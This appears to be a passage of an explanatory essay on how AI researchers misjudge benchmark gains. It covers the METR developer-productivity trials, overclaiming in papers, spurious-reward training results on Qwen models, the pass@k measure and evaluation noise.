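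Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and assigned five to each of five topics. About two-thirds of the recruits had published on their topic. They spent an average of nine minutes on each pair, and Wen and colleagues took the majority vote of each group of five. They compared these votes with the answers of a version of the language model GPT-4.1 that they had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given access to older papers.

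The experts' majority vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. The trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best expert on each topic raised the human score to 60%, but Wen and colleagues chose those experts by their results on the same questions, so luck probably inflated that figure.

With 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly lie between about 35% and 63%. The pairs were also hard. The trained system got 77% on the full set of 1,585, so experts might do better on a typical pair too.

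Even if experts are no better than chance, this would show ignorance but not necessarily bias, which should push their answers in a particular direction. The votes show little sign that the experts leaned the same way. Individuals agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five members had tossed coins. Wen and colleagues do report one possible bias. In pairs where the more mathematically complex idea had performed worse, its complexity often misled the experts. Confirming a preference for complexity would also require checking pairs where the complex idea had won, because experts who prefer complexity should do unusually well on those.

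Two follow-ups in 2026 make it less likely that the experts failed only because the outcomes are unpredictable. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) built a set of 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards. A small model trained on most of these pairs picked the winner in 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a much larger model without that training. Past results evidently contain patterns that help predict new ones.

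In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models a harder task: predicting the exact score after each of 288 changes that AI models had proposed to machine-learning programs. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, but its predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in outcomes. All five models underestimated large changes in score. Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models were more optimistic about their own ideas than other models were about the same ideas. The experiment did not test human researchers in the same way, so it does not show whether people would do worse.

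Predicting a result is also a different skill from explaining one. A researcher who cannot guess which of two training methods will score higher may still be good at spotting, once the scores are in, that test questions leaked into the training data. But if experts could not have predicted which method would raise a score, their explanation of why it did probably deserves less confidence than it seems to in hindsight.

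### Feeling faster while working slower

In a 2025 trial, software developers misjudged how AI tools had affected the speed of their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which was run by METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI models. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large, public software projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that they wanted to do anyway, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI tools, and they recorded how long the work took.

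Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result, and asked the developers at the end of the study to estimate how much AI had changed their working time.

| Source of the estimate | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| Developers, forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, estimate after the study | −20% |
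| Measured result | +19% |

The developers expected to save time, took longer, and still believed afterwards that they had saved almost as much time as they had expected.

The experts' forecast of 38% was a sensible reading of the literature, since earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers 21% or 56% faster, though on artificial tasks. The developers' final estimate is harder to defend because they had done the work themselves.

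The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the time the tasks took, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which nobody could observe directly. A developer who fixes a bug with AI in 70 minutes never finds out how long the same bug would have taken without it. To estimate the saving, the developer has to imagine that time, and if the imagined time is too long, the tool will seem to help when it doesn't.

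People reading benchmark results can make the same mistake when they assume they know how the old model would have done with the new prompt instead of testing it.

A wrong baseline doesn't explain why the developers erred in AI's favour. They may have confused ease with speed, like the students who overrated rereading. Some said that working with AI took less effort, but Becker and colleagues found only unclear evidence that this contributed to the slowdown. Screen recordings showed that when the developers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up. They instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The time spent on these tasks may be easy to overlook. Confirmation bias could also explain the errors, because the developers had expected AI to help, but the trial did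 not vary their expectations.

The trial was small, and most of the developers were not AI researchers. They had worked on their projects for five years on average and knew them very well, which probably left less for AI to contribute. They also reported their own working times, although other measures gave similar results. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI slows programmers in general.

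### Later evidence of a speed-up

AI tools have improved a lot since then, and METR no longer treats the slowdown as a guide to their current effect. It started a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they consider this experiment's results unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

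The raw estimates suggest a speed-up. According to METR (2026), returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change, whereas the interval for the original slowdown ran from 2% to 39% more time.

The main problem is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept the restriction. If the missing developers and tasks were those that AI helped most, the true speed-up is larger than the measured one.

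METR thinks this is likely, and that developers probably got more help from AI in early 2026 than a year before. But the argument depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up. The first trial is a reason to doubt their estimates of AI's overall effect, though they may still be good at telling which tasks suit it best. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, and a developer would be unlikely to perceive a difference that large if there were none.

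More recent work also points to real gains. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to help them speed up a program that trains a language model. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This 1.8-times speed-up is relative to using the older model, not to working without AI.

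METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, about how much more value they produced with AI. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, they reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. These workers may well be right, and value differs from speed. But the developers in the 2025 trial were also sure that AI was helping them, so the survey would not be convincing without the experiment.

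The 2025 trial remains good evidence of a misjudgement even though AI has since improved, because it compared developers' beliefs about the tools they had with measurements from the same period.

### Claims in published papers

Two recent projects examine whether researchers' published claims about benchmark gains are stronger than the evidence supports.

In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) developed an automatic way to measure overstatement. They collected 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR, another major machine-learning conference. Eight language models picked out the evidence for each claim in the rest of the paper, then scored the claim from 0 (fully supported) to 1 (clearly exaggerated). The models scored each claim first from the paper alone and again after reading its peer reviews. Reading the reviews raised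 the scores slightly.

In one example, James and colleagues rewrote a claim from a paper on how language models represent sentences, but left the evidence unchanged. A version that began "We formally prove" scored 0.85 because the evidence included experiments but no proof. A version that described the finding as an observation, and as one of several factors at work, scored 0.1.

In a small human check of these scores, two evaluators with PhD-level training rated 30 claims each. Their ratings agreed with the automatic scores at 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The project also used only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score, and such papers may not be typical. It provides a tool for finding exaggerated claims, but its results are not a sound estimate of how many AI papers exaggerate, and they don't show whether the writers believed what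 they wrote.

In *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, YongKyung Oh (2026) examines how AI researchers use the phrase "state of the art." At major AI conferences, often more than 30% of accepted papers use it in their abstracts. Researchers usually base the claim on a higher average score across several tasks. Oh argues that readers may also take it to mean that the new model is better by a meaningful amount, wins on most tasks, and would keep its lead if the set of tasks changed a little.

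Each of these three properties has a simple test. Let $\delta$ be the winner's lead on a single task, which is negative if the winner did worse on that task. The size test divides the average lead by how much the lead varies between tasks,

$$d = \frac{\bar{\delta}}{s_\delta}$$

and the winner fails if $d$ is 0.2 or less. It fails the consistency test if it wins on 60% of the tasks or fewer. It fails the stability test if removing a fifth of the tasks, or fewer, is enough to wipe out its lead.

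Suppose a new model scores 30 points higher than another model in one school subject and one point lower in each of nine others. Its average is 2.1 points higher, so it ranks first. It just passes the size test, with $d$ at about 0.21, but its lead disappears if that one subject is dropped. A student who wanted help with any of the other nine subjects would do slightly better with the second-ranked model.

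Oh applied the tests to ten public leaderboards, comparing every pair among the top 20 models, or the top 14 on two of them. In more than half of the comparisons, the model with the better average failed at least one test. The share ranged from 39% on a leaderboard for MMLU, the set of college-level questions, to 75% on one for forecasting time series such as electricity demand. It was below half on both leaderboards for general language models (39% and 44%), so the overall figure overstates the problem for the models that get the most public attention. But the results were worse at the very top of the MMLU ranking, where claims to be the best are most common and the top two models were less than a tenth of a percentage point apart.

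These are failures of leaderboard comparisons, and Oh did not check what developers had claimed about their models. Many of the pairs were probably near-ties that nobody had described as a breakthrough. A model can also fail because the tasks measure very different abilities, in which case it may have a real advantage on some of them. A researcher who uses "state of the art" to mean only "highest average so far" has not misjudged anything, although a reader may misunderstand. The analysis shows that first place is often weaker evidence than people might assume, but not that the researchers themselves overestimate their results.

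### Incentives as another explanation

Authors can write an exaggerated abstract because they have fooled themselves, or because they expect a modest one to fail. Oh lists both subconscious bias and publication pressure among the reasons overclaiming persists, but tests neither. James and colleagues also note that authors have an incentive to make abstracts eye-catching. Grant applications and product launches create similar pressure, particularly when a company reports benchmark scores to shareholders.

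One way to tell deliberate exaggeration from honest misjudgment is to ask people what they think when exaggerating would gain them nothing. If their answers become accurate in private, or when someone pays them for accuracy, they were probably exaggerating deliberately in public. If their answers are still too optimistic, they probably believe what they are saying.

On this test, the errors in the existing studies seem sincere. The NeurIPS authors gave confidential forecasts that could not affect the decision on their papers, yet were still far too optimistic. METR paid its developers by the hour, whether or not AI helped them. It also offered the machine-learning experts up to $50, and in some cases $100, for an accurate forecast, and their average was still far off. The sums were small, and Becker and colleagues acknowledge that an expert could not always maximise the reward by reporting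 an honest belief. Still, none of these people had an obvious reason to misstate their beliefs.

But none of them was announcing a benchmark gain. Researchers could test published claims in the same way by confidentially asking authors how likely their gain was to hold up on fresh problems, paying them for accurate forecasts, and comparing their answers with the wording of their abstracts. Authors would be overconfident if they sincerely said 95% and turned out to be right half the time. Those who privately gave their result a 40% chance while writing that their method "consistently outperforms" others would be responding to incentives.

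Researchers who privately believe their optimistic claims are not consciously lying, but the pressure to publish may still have produced their optimism. A team whose funding depends on a result will want it to be true, and motivated reasoning can turn this wish into an honest belief. To find out whether incentives have this effect, an experimenter would have to change what people stand to gain and see whether their private beliefs change too.

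Selective publication can also make exaggerated results common, even if no researcher exaggerates. Suppose twenty teams try a useless training method on the addition benchmark, each testing its model on 200 problems before training and 200 new ones afterwards. About three teams will see a gain of five points or more by luck. If journals accept only those three papers, every published gain will be false, even though all twenty teams measured and reported honestly and the three successful teams may have had no unusual bias.

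Commercial incentives can further limit the evidence available to outsiders. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal information about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it disclosed the removals. But readers cannot check METR's interpretation of the removed evidence, and METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. If readers reach the wrong conclusion in such a case, missing information may explain the error better than bias does.

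### The same gain under different hopes

None of these studies showed AI researchers the same benchmark gain while varying the result they hoped for or the benchmark's name, so the evidence that researchers are biased towards reading gains as learning is indirect. It consists of overconfidence about related questions and the experiments on motivated reasoning and on reviewers in other fields.

An experimenter could test directly, and fairly cheaply, whether AI researchers misjudge results. Several hundred researchers would read the same report, in which a model's score on 200 addition problems rises from 60% to 67% after training. The report would describe the prompts, the scoring program and the training data in enough detail that several explanations for the rise remained plausible. Each researcher would estimate the probability that the model would also do better on new problems, and choose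 which checks to run first. The experimenter would already have tested the model on new problems, so the estimates could be compared with the actual result.

The researchers' hopes are the difficult part to vary. The experimenter could promise half of the researchers, chosen at random, a bonus if the method worked, and the other half a bonus if it failed. This would be better than telling half of them that the method came from their own laboratory, because they might know that the laboratory is careful and so reasonably trust the method more. A randomly assigned bonus gives no evidence about the method, so if the group rewarded for success gave clearly higher probabilities that the method would work, the Bayesian defence of uneven judgement would not apply. To keep the answers sincere, the experimenter would also have to pay enough for accuracy that nobody could gain by shading an answer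 towards the bonus.

The benchmark's name would be easier to vary. Half of the reports could call it a test of mathematical reasoning and the other half a test of three-digit sums, with the same sample problems in both. Researchers who looked at the problems would have no reason to expect the model to do better on new sums or on algebra when the report called the benchmark a test of mathematical reasoning.

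## Can a score rise after training when the training taught nothing new?

A score can rise even when training taught the model nothing new. In 2025, researchers trained a language model on mathematics problems but rewarded its answers at random, and its score on a popular benchmark rose by more than 21 percentage points. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the model cannot have learned mathematics from them. Other researchers looked for the source of the gain and found evidence of poor elicitation, contamination and a low baseline. These problems can also make a training method that works look more effective than it is.

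### Rewards that a program can check

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make rewarded behavior more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the model's final answer with a known solution and gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This suits mathematics, where a program can check most answers.

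A common algorithm for this training, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model write several answers to each problem and compares them with one another. Each answer gets an "advantage",

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then makes the wording of the right answers more likely and the wording of the wrong ones slightly less likely.

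### Rewards from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much this method's success depends on correct rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a fairly small model specialised in mathematics. Before training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. They then repeated the training with less and less sensible rewards.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
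|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| The model's most common answer, using only problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a simulated coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Rewarding wrong answers could still have taught the model something. Shao and colleagues point out that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, and that the model had to produce a readable answer to earn a reward. The coin toss is a cleaner test because the reward did not depend on what the model had written. When the odds of a reward were changed to 70%, 30% or even 0.1%, the score still eventually rose by 15 to 20 points. When no answer ever earned a reward, the score did not change.

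Spurious rewards nearly always failed to improve two other families of models, Llama and OLMo. The OLMo models improved significantly only with correct rewards, and some models got worse with spurious ones. If random rewards could teach mathematics, these models should have learned it too. The explanation therefore had to involve something the Qwen models had acquired in pretraining.

### Strengthening an old habit

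Shao and colleagues' explanation is that the training strengthened a useful habit. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and only predicted the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers in ordinary language. After training on random rewards, the model wrote code in 95.6% of its answers.

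A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. If both accuracy rates had stayed the same and only the share of answers with code had changed, the new score would have been

$$0.956 \times 60.9\% + 0.044 \times 28.0\% \approx 59.5\%$$

That is about 10 points above the starting score, or nearly half of the gain from random rewards. The estimate could be too high or too low, because the model may have used code on problems suited to code and benefited less from it on others.

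Shao and colleagues also changed the habit directly by making the untrained model begin every answer with a sentence proposing to use Python. Its score rose by 15 points. The same opening lowered one Llama model's score by 21.6 points, as expected if it helps only models that are already good at reasoning in code.

They then tried to prevent the habit by withholding rewards from any answer that contained code. Under this rule, rewards for putting an answer in a box no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But rewards for wrong answers still produced the full gain on MATH-500, so code cannot explain all of the improvement. The model also sometimes repeated the same text over and over, and rewarding it for avoiding this raised its score too.

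It is puzzling that random rewards strengthened one habit. When rewards are random, the average advantage of any answer is zero, so upward and downward pushes should cancel out. Shao and colleagues trace the imbalance to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far the model can move in one round of training. In their experiments, clipping blocked further upward pushes once a token (a word or part of a word) had become 20% more likely than at the start of the round, and further downward pushes once it had become 20% less likely.

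These limits affect common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 85% would have an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach, so upward pushes always count. If the token falls below its lower limit of 68%, only upward pushes count. Together, these effects make the token more likely. A token with a probability of 2% easily passes its upper limit of 2.4%, and after that only downward pushes count. Common habits therefore tend to grow and rare ones tend not to spread, whether or not the common habits are any good.

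When Shao and colleagues turned off clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, though a few runs improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how widely a model spreads its choices, without extracting information from the rewards. Clipping is a well-supported explanation for why random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction, but it doesn't explain why Qwen's most common behaviours were so successful on this benchmark.

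### Remembered problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the MATH-500 benchmark during pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they gave the model only the first 60% of each problem and had it continue the text. It reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer to 53.6%. The corresponding figures for a Llama model of similar size were 3.8% and 2.4%.

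The evidence of contamination is strong. In one case, a question asked how many whole numbers $n$ greater than 1 make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power, but a related Qwen model saw only the part before the condition about $2^{24}$. It filled in the condition and correctly answered 7, which a model that had never seen the problem could hardly do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions from a benchmark released in May 2025, after the model came out, and answered only 2% correctly.

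But even if a model has seen a test, the leak may not be why its score rose. To check whether it was, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems by combining random numbers and operations. They trained the model on 700 problems of a given length and set 300 aside. Correct rewards steadily improved its results. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable improvements, which faded as the problems grew from 5 steps to 10. Rewarding mistakes made the model collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had helped on MATH-500 by getting the model to retrieve memorized answers.

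But the new problems are long calculations with decimal answers, while MATH-500 has algebra and number theory problems stated in words. Wu and colleagues also had to give partial credit for nearly right answers because exact matches were so rare. Random rewards might have failed because the model had no underused habit that helped with such calculations. A cleaner comparison would use new problems of the same kind as those in MATH-500.

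AIME, an American mathematics competition, comes closer to this. On the 2024 problems, random rewards raised the model's score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 problems, written after the model's release, Shao and colleagues found that none of the incorrect or weak rewards changed the score by more than 4.5 points, while correct rewards did clearly better. Each year has only 30 problems, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the pattern fits contamination well. It also fits the idea that the model's old habits are less useful on less familiar problems.

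Memorized answers cannot explain everything either. Shao and colleagues report that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, although a model that only recalled answers should have failed. When they rewrote the story around a problem, the model stopped using code. One explanation is that pretraining included many problems very similar to those in the benchmark, with solutions in Python. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a 2025 Interconnects newsletter post by a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, gives this explanation but notes that nobody can confirm it without the training data.

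If that is right, the code habit and the contamination are partly the same thing. Wu and colleagues found Python in answers that the model seemed to have memorized. They still reject the code explanation, partly because the model's answers before and after training were much more alike on MATH-500 than on the new arithmetic problems. Recall could explain this similarity, but so could the model's continued use of a familiar method.

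A later paper, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), identifies layers in the model that it associates with a switch from reasoning to memorized answers. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of what is in dispute, so the result is better evidence of where recall might happen than of how much of the gain came from recall.

### An untrained model that scored too low

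In the debate so far, no one questioned the starting score of 49.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu did so in a critique of seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with scores from the model's developers or from standardised tests, and found that the starting score was too low in most of the papers. Some trained models scored lower than their untrained versions had in those other tests.

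For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the critics took their figure of 64.3% from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Prabhu co-wrote both works, so the check was not completely independent. But in the comments on the critique's LessWrong version, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, the critics cited two other papers with similar results, 63.6% and 64.8%.

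Using the higher baseline of 64.3% removes most of the gain from random rewards. Those rewards had brought the model to 70.8%, which is 6.5 points above the higher baseline, compared with 21.4 points above the lower one. The model that earned rewards just for boxing its answers finished at 63.2%, slightly below the higher baseline.

Even 64.3% may be too low. Shao and colleagues tried several prompts on the untrained model, and its score ranged from 49.4% to 68.8%. The best prompt was meaningless Latin placeholder text. Wu and colleagues got 72.2% from the untrained model by leaving out the chat template, the standard markers that divide a conversation into turns. With the template, it scored 50.6%.

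| How the untrained model took the test | Its score | Gain left for random rewards | Gain left for correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt (Shao and colleagues) | 49.4% | 21.4 | 29.1 |
| Standardised test (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | 64.3% | 6.5 | 14.2 |
| Latin placeholder text (Shao and colleagues) | 68.8% | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| No chat template (Wu and colleagues) | 72.2% | −1.4 | 6.3 |

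The last two columns show the trained models' scores, 70.8% and 78.5%, minus each starting score. With the most favourable baseline, random rewards produce no gain, while correct rewards still add about six points.

A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that this subtraction compares an untrained model tested under one set of conditions with a trained model tested under another. If better conditions raised both scores by 15 points, the original gain would be correct. Testing both models in the same way would solve the problem, but Chandak and colleagues replied that they could not do this because, as far as they knew, the papers' authors had not released the trained models.

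An experiment by Shao and colleagues partly answers the objection. They repeated the training with different prompts, each time using the same prompt for training and testing. The runs with three of these prompts started at 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2% but reached similar final scores. As the critics' explanation predicts, a better prompt raised the starting score more than the final score.

Shao and colleagues' figure of 49.4% correctly measures how the untrained model did with the default prompt that Qwen's developers supplied. Wu and colleagues got almost the same score with the official chat template. It would be an error, though, to treat that figure as the most the untrained model could do. Formatting explains part of the low score, since the scoring program could not read about a fifth of the answers. But it does not fully explain the differences between the five prompts, because the placeholder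 text produced the highest score even though the program could read more of the answers from at least one other prompt.

The baseline critique and the code explanation are therefore compatible. The default prompt poorly elicited what the model could already do, and training with random rewards then made up much of the difference. Chandak and colleagues object to calling this an improvement in reasoning because a tester could have achieved it without training, by changing the prompt and settings.

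### Counting more than one attempt

The same question applies to training with correct rewards, which matters much more because developers use it. Such training might give a model new abilities or make it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. A score based on one attempt per problem cannot show which happened.

Researchers therefore often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt,

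$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and the benchmark score is the average over all the problems.

Suppose an untrained model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, the model's average score rises from 10% to 54%. With 16 attempts per problem, the untrained model solves about 81% of the problems on average, and the trained model solves only 60%. Training has made the model much more useful to someone who asks once, but has reduced the number of problems it can solve from ten to six.

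In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues reported that models trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. The researchers concluded that this kind of training mostly made models more likely to find solutions they could already reach, whereas training on worked solutions from a stronger model could extend what a model was able to solve.

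One reply was that the training had been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, whereas the main runs in *Spurious Rewards* lasted 300 steps and used only mathematics. The longer training improved results across a wide range of $k$, and the trained model solved some tasks that the original had failed in every attempt. The improvement tended to be largest where the original model had been weakest.

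Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment also suggests that correct rewards can do more than improve reliability. After training on correct rewards, the Qwen model scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version, on problems it could not have memorized. The Llama model did not pass the same mark. Sixteen attempts is fairly few, though, and the untrained Qwen model might have matched the trained one with several hundred.

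Both sides depend on a measure that can err in either direction. With enough attempts, a model can succeed by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time, which can make an untrained model look more capable than it is. The measure can also miss a real ability, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem would fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. A researcher who then saw the trained model succeed could mistake a rare ability for a new one.

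People also disagree about what "learning" means. If training raises a model's chance of solving a type of problem from one in a thousand to nine in ten, and the improvement carries over to new problems, it seems strange to say that the model has learned nothing. A student who improved that much would pass an exam they had previously failed. The finding by Yue and colleagues is best understood as a claim about which problems a model can solve at all, and it does not make greater reliability worthless.

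By 2026, researchers agreed much more about random rewards than about correct ones. In a February revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues wrote that random rewards can produce large gains "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The summary of *Spurious Rewards* for ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, recommends using such rewards as a control. A researcher testing a new training method would also train the model with random rewards and check that the new method did clearly better.

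With correct rewards, short training largely brings out abilities that a model like Qwen2.5-Math-7B already has, while longer and more varied training can probably add new ones. Shao and colleagues saw a hint of this difference in their data. When rewards were correct, the share of answers containing code first rose and then fell as the model became more accurate in ordinary language, whereas the model trained on random rewards kept relying on code.

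None of these experiments can show what reinforcement learning does in the largest AI systems. The Interconnects post argued in 2025 that academic projects used far less computing power than the leading companies, and that more computing power would eventually allow reinforcement learning to teach models new behaviour. It noted that reinforcement learning had already taught programs to play Go and chess better than any human, so the method is not inherently limited to behaviour a model already has.

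### Why the gain was easy to believe

The seven papers that Chandak and colleagues examined had each received between about 50,000 and more than 500,000 views on X. Shao and colleagues introduced their paper with "Our findings shocked us" and described "massive" gains. Academic research on RLVR usually used Qwen models, so several teams could get similar results from the same unusual model. Those results looked like independent confirmation despite sharing a weakness. Chandak and colleagues sympathised with the pressure to publish quickly in a fast-moving field.

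In their first paper, Shao and colleagues proposed that training was surfacing abilities from pretraining, not that random rewards had taught the model mathematics. They also warned other researchers not to rely on Qwen alone, and included the table of prompts that makes the low baseline visible. Their general explanation was right, but they still presented the whole 21.4 points as the effect of training in their headline figure.

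Cognitive bias may have played a part, but this is conjecture. A low score for the untrained model makes a new training method look better, so researchers may have had less reason to investigate it than they would a disappointing final score. The World Bank applicants, who overlooked coding errors more often when results matched their expectations, are a weak precedent. But nobody has compared how thoroughly these seven teams checked their starting and final scores. A researcher with no preference about the result might also have used the developers' default prompt.

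Thinking of models as if they were human could have influenced readers in a similar way. A pupil whose mark rises from 49% to 71% after a course has almost certainly learned something, because pupils rarely lose 20 points over the wording at the top of an exam paper, and adding a paragraph of Latin would not help them. Someone who thinks of a model as a pupil may therefore never wonder whether the model's first score was fair. This is plausible, but view counts do not show what readers concluded, and nobody surveyed them.

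Correct rewards did better than random ones on MATH-500 and were the only ones that worked reliably on the new arithmetic problems. Readers who already doubted reinforcement learning could still have made the opposite mistake and taken the success of random rewards as proof that the training never teaches anything. The critique could be overread in the same way. The LessWrong commenter who questioned the subtraction first thought the critique showed that the other papers were probably worthless, but after the exchange concluded only that they gave too little evidence for confidence in their claims.

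## How much improvement appears when nothing has changed?

A benchmark score is only an estimate, so a gain can be false even if the starting score is fair. If a tester gives an unchanged model the same kind of test twice, the second score will be higher nearly half the time. The null is the apparent gain measured when the model has not changed. A gain is evidence of learning only if it clearly exceeds the null, which can be a fraction of a point on one test and more than ten points on another.

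### How far a score can miss

Suppose a model would get a share $p$ of all questions of some kind right, and a tester draws $n$ of them at random. The score will typically miss $p$ by about one standard error,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and about 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of $p$. For a model at 70% on 500 questions, the standard error is about 2 points. At 50% on 30 questions, the length of one year's AIME problem set, it is about 9 points.

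A gain is the difference between two scores, and both can be off by chance. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single score. On the 500-question test, the 95% margin is 1.96 × 1.41 × 2.05, or about 5.7 points, so an unchanged model could easily score 70% one week and 74% the next. On the 30-question test, the margin is about 25 points, so even a rise from 15 right answers to 22, or about 23 points, would fall inside it.

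These margins apply when the two tests use different questions. Most comparisons use the same ones, which makes them more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of error:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{data variance} + \text{prediction variance}$$

Data variance comes from which questions happen to be on the test, and prediction variance comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Two pupils who sit different exams may score differently only because one exam was easier, and giving them the same exam removes much of that problem.

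Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb for many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models that answer the same questions is about as large as that of a single score. The margin on the 500-question test then falls from 5.7 points to about 4. Averaging several answers to each question reduces it further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest statistically significant difference falls from 11 points to between 2 and 4 when testers give both models the same questions and average several answers to each.

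### Running the same test again

If an unchanged model takes the same test twice, its score can change only because its answers vary. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. They tested agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, and ran each configuration ten times.

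The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One Qwen model averaged 23.9%, but its runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. Its scores had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the difference between two runs has a 95% margin of nearly 4 points. Papers often claim improvements of 2 or 3 points based on one run of each system.

The variation remained when Bjarnason and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. At that setting a model always picks the most probable next token, so its output should be the same every time. But computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, and a tiny difference can change which token is most probable. An agent builds each step on earlier ones, so an early change can lead it to a different solution.

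Scores on small tests vary even more. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), and found that accuracy on the 30 AIME problems from 2024 could vary by up to 15 points. In *When Elo Lies* (2026), one model's rating on programming contests was 1,832 in one run and 1,483 in another run on the same problems. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a player rated 349 points above an opponent should win about 88% of their games.

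Some tests are less noisy. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 150 short tasks that required calling the right software function with the right inputs. Over ten runs at temperature zero, at most 2.7% of the tasks changed from right to wrong or back. Harmless changes to the prompt, such as a neutral label around the request, moved the average scores by no more than about 2 points but changed which tasks the models got right. An unchanged model's average score can therefore vary little while its results on individual tasks vary much more.

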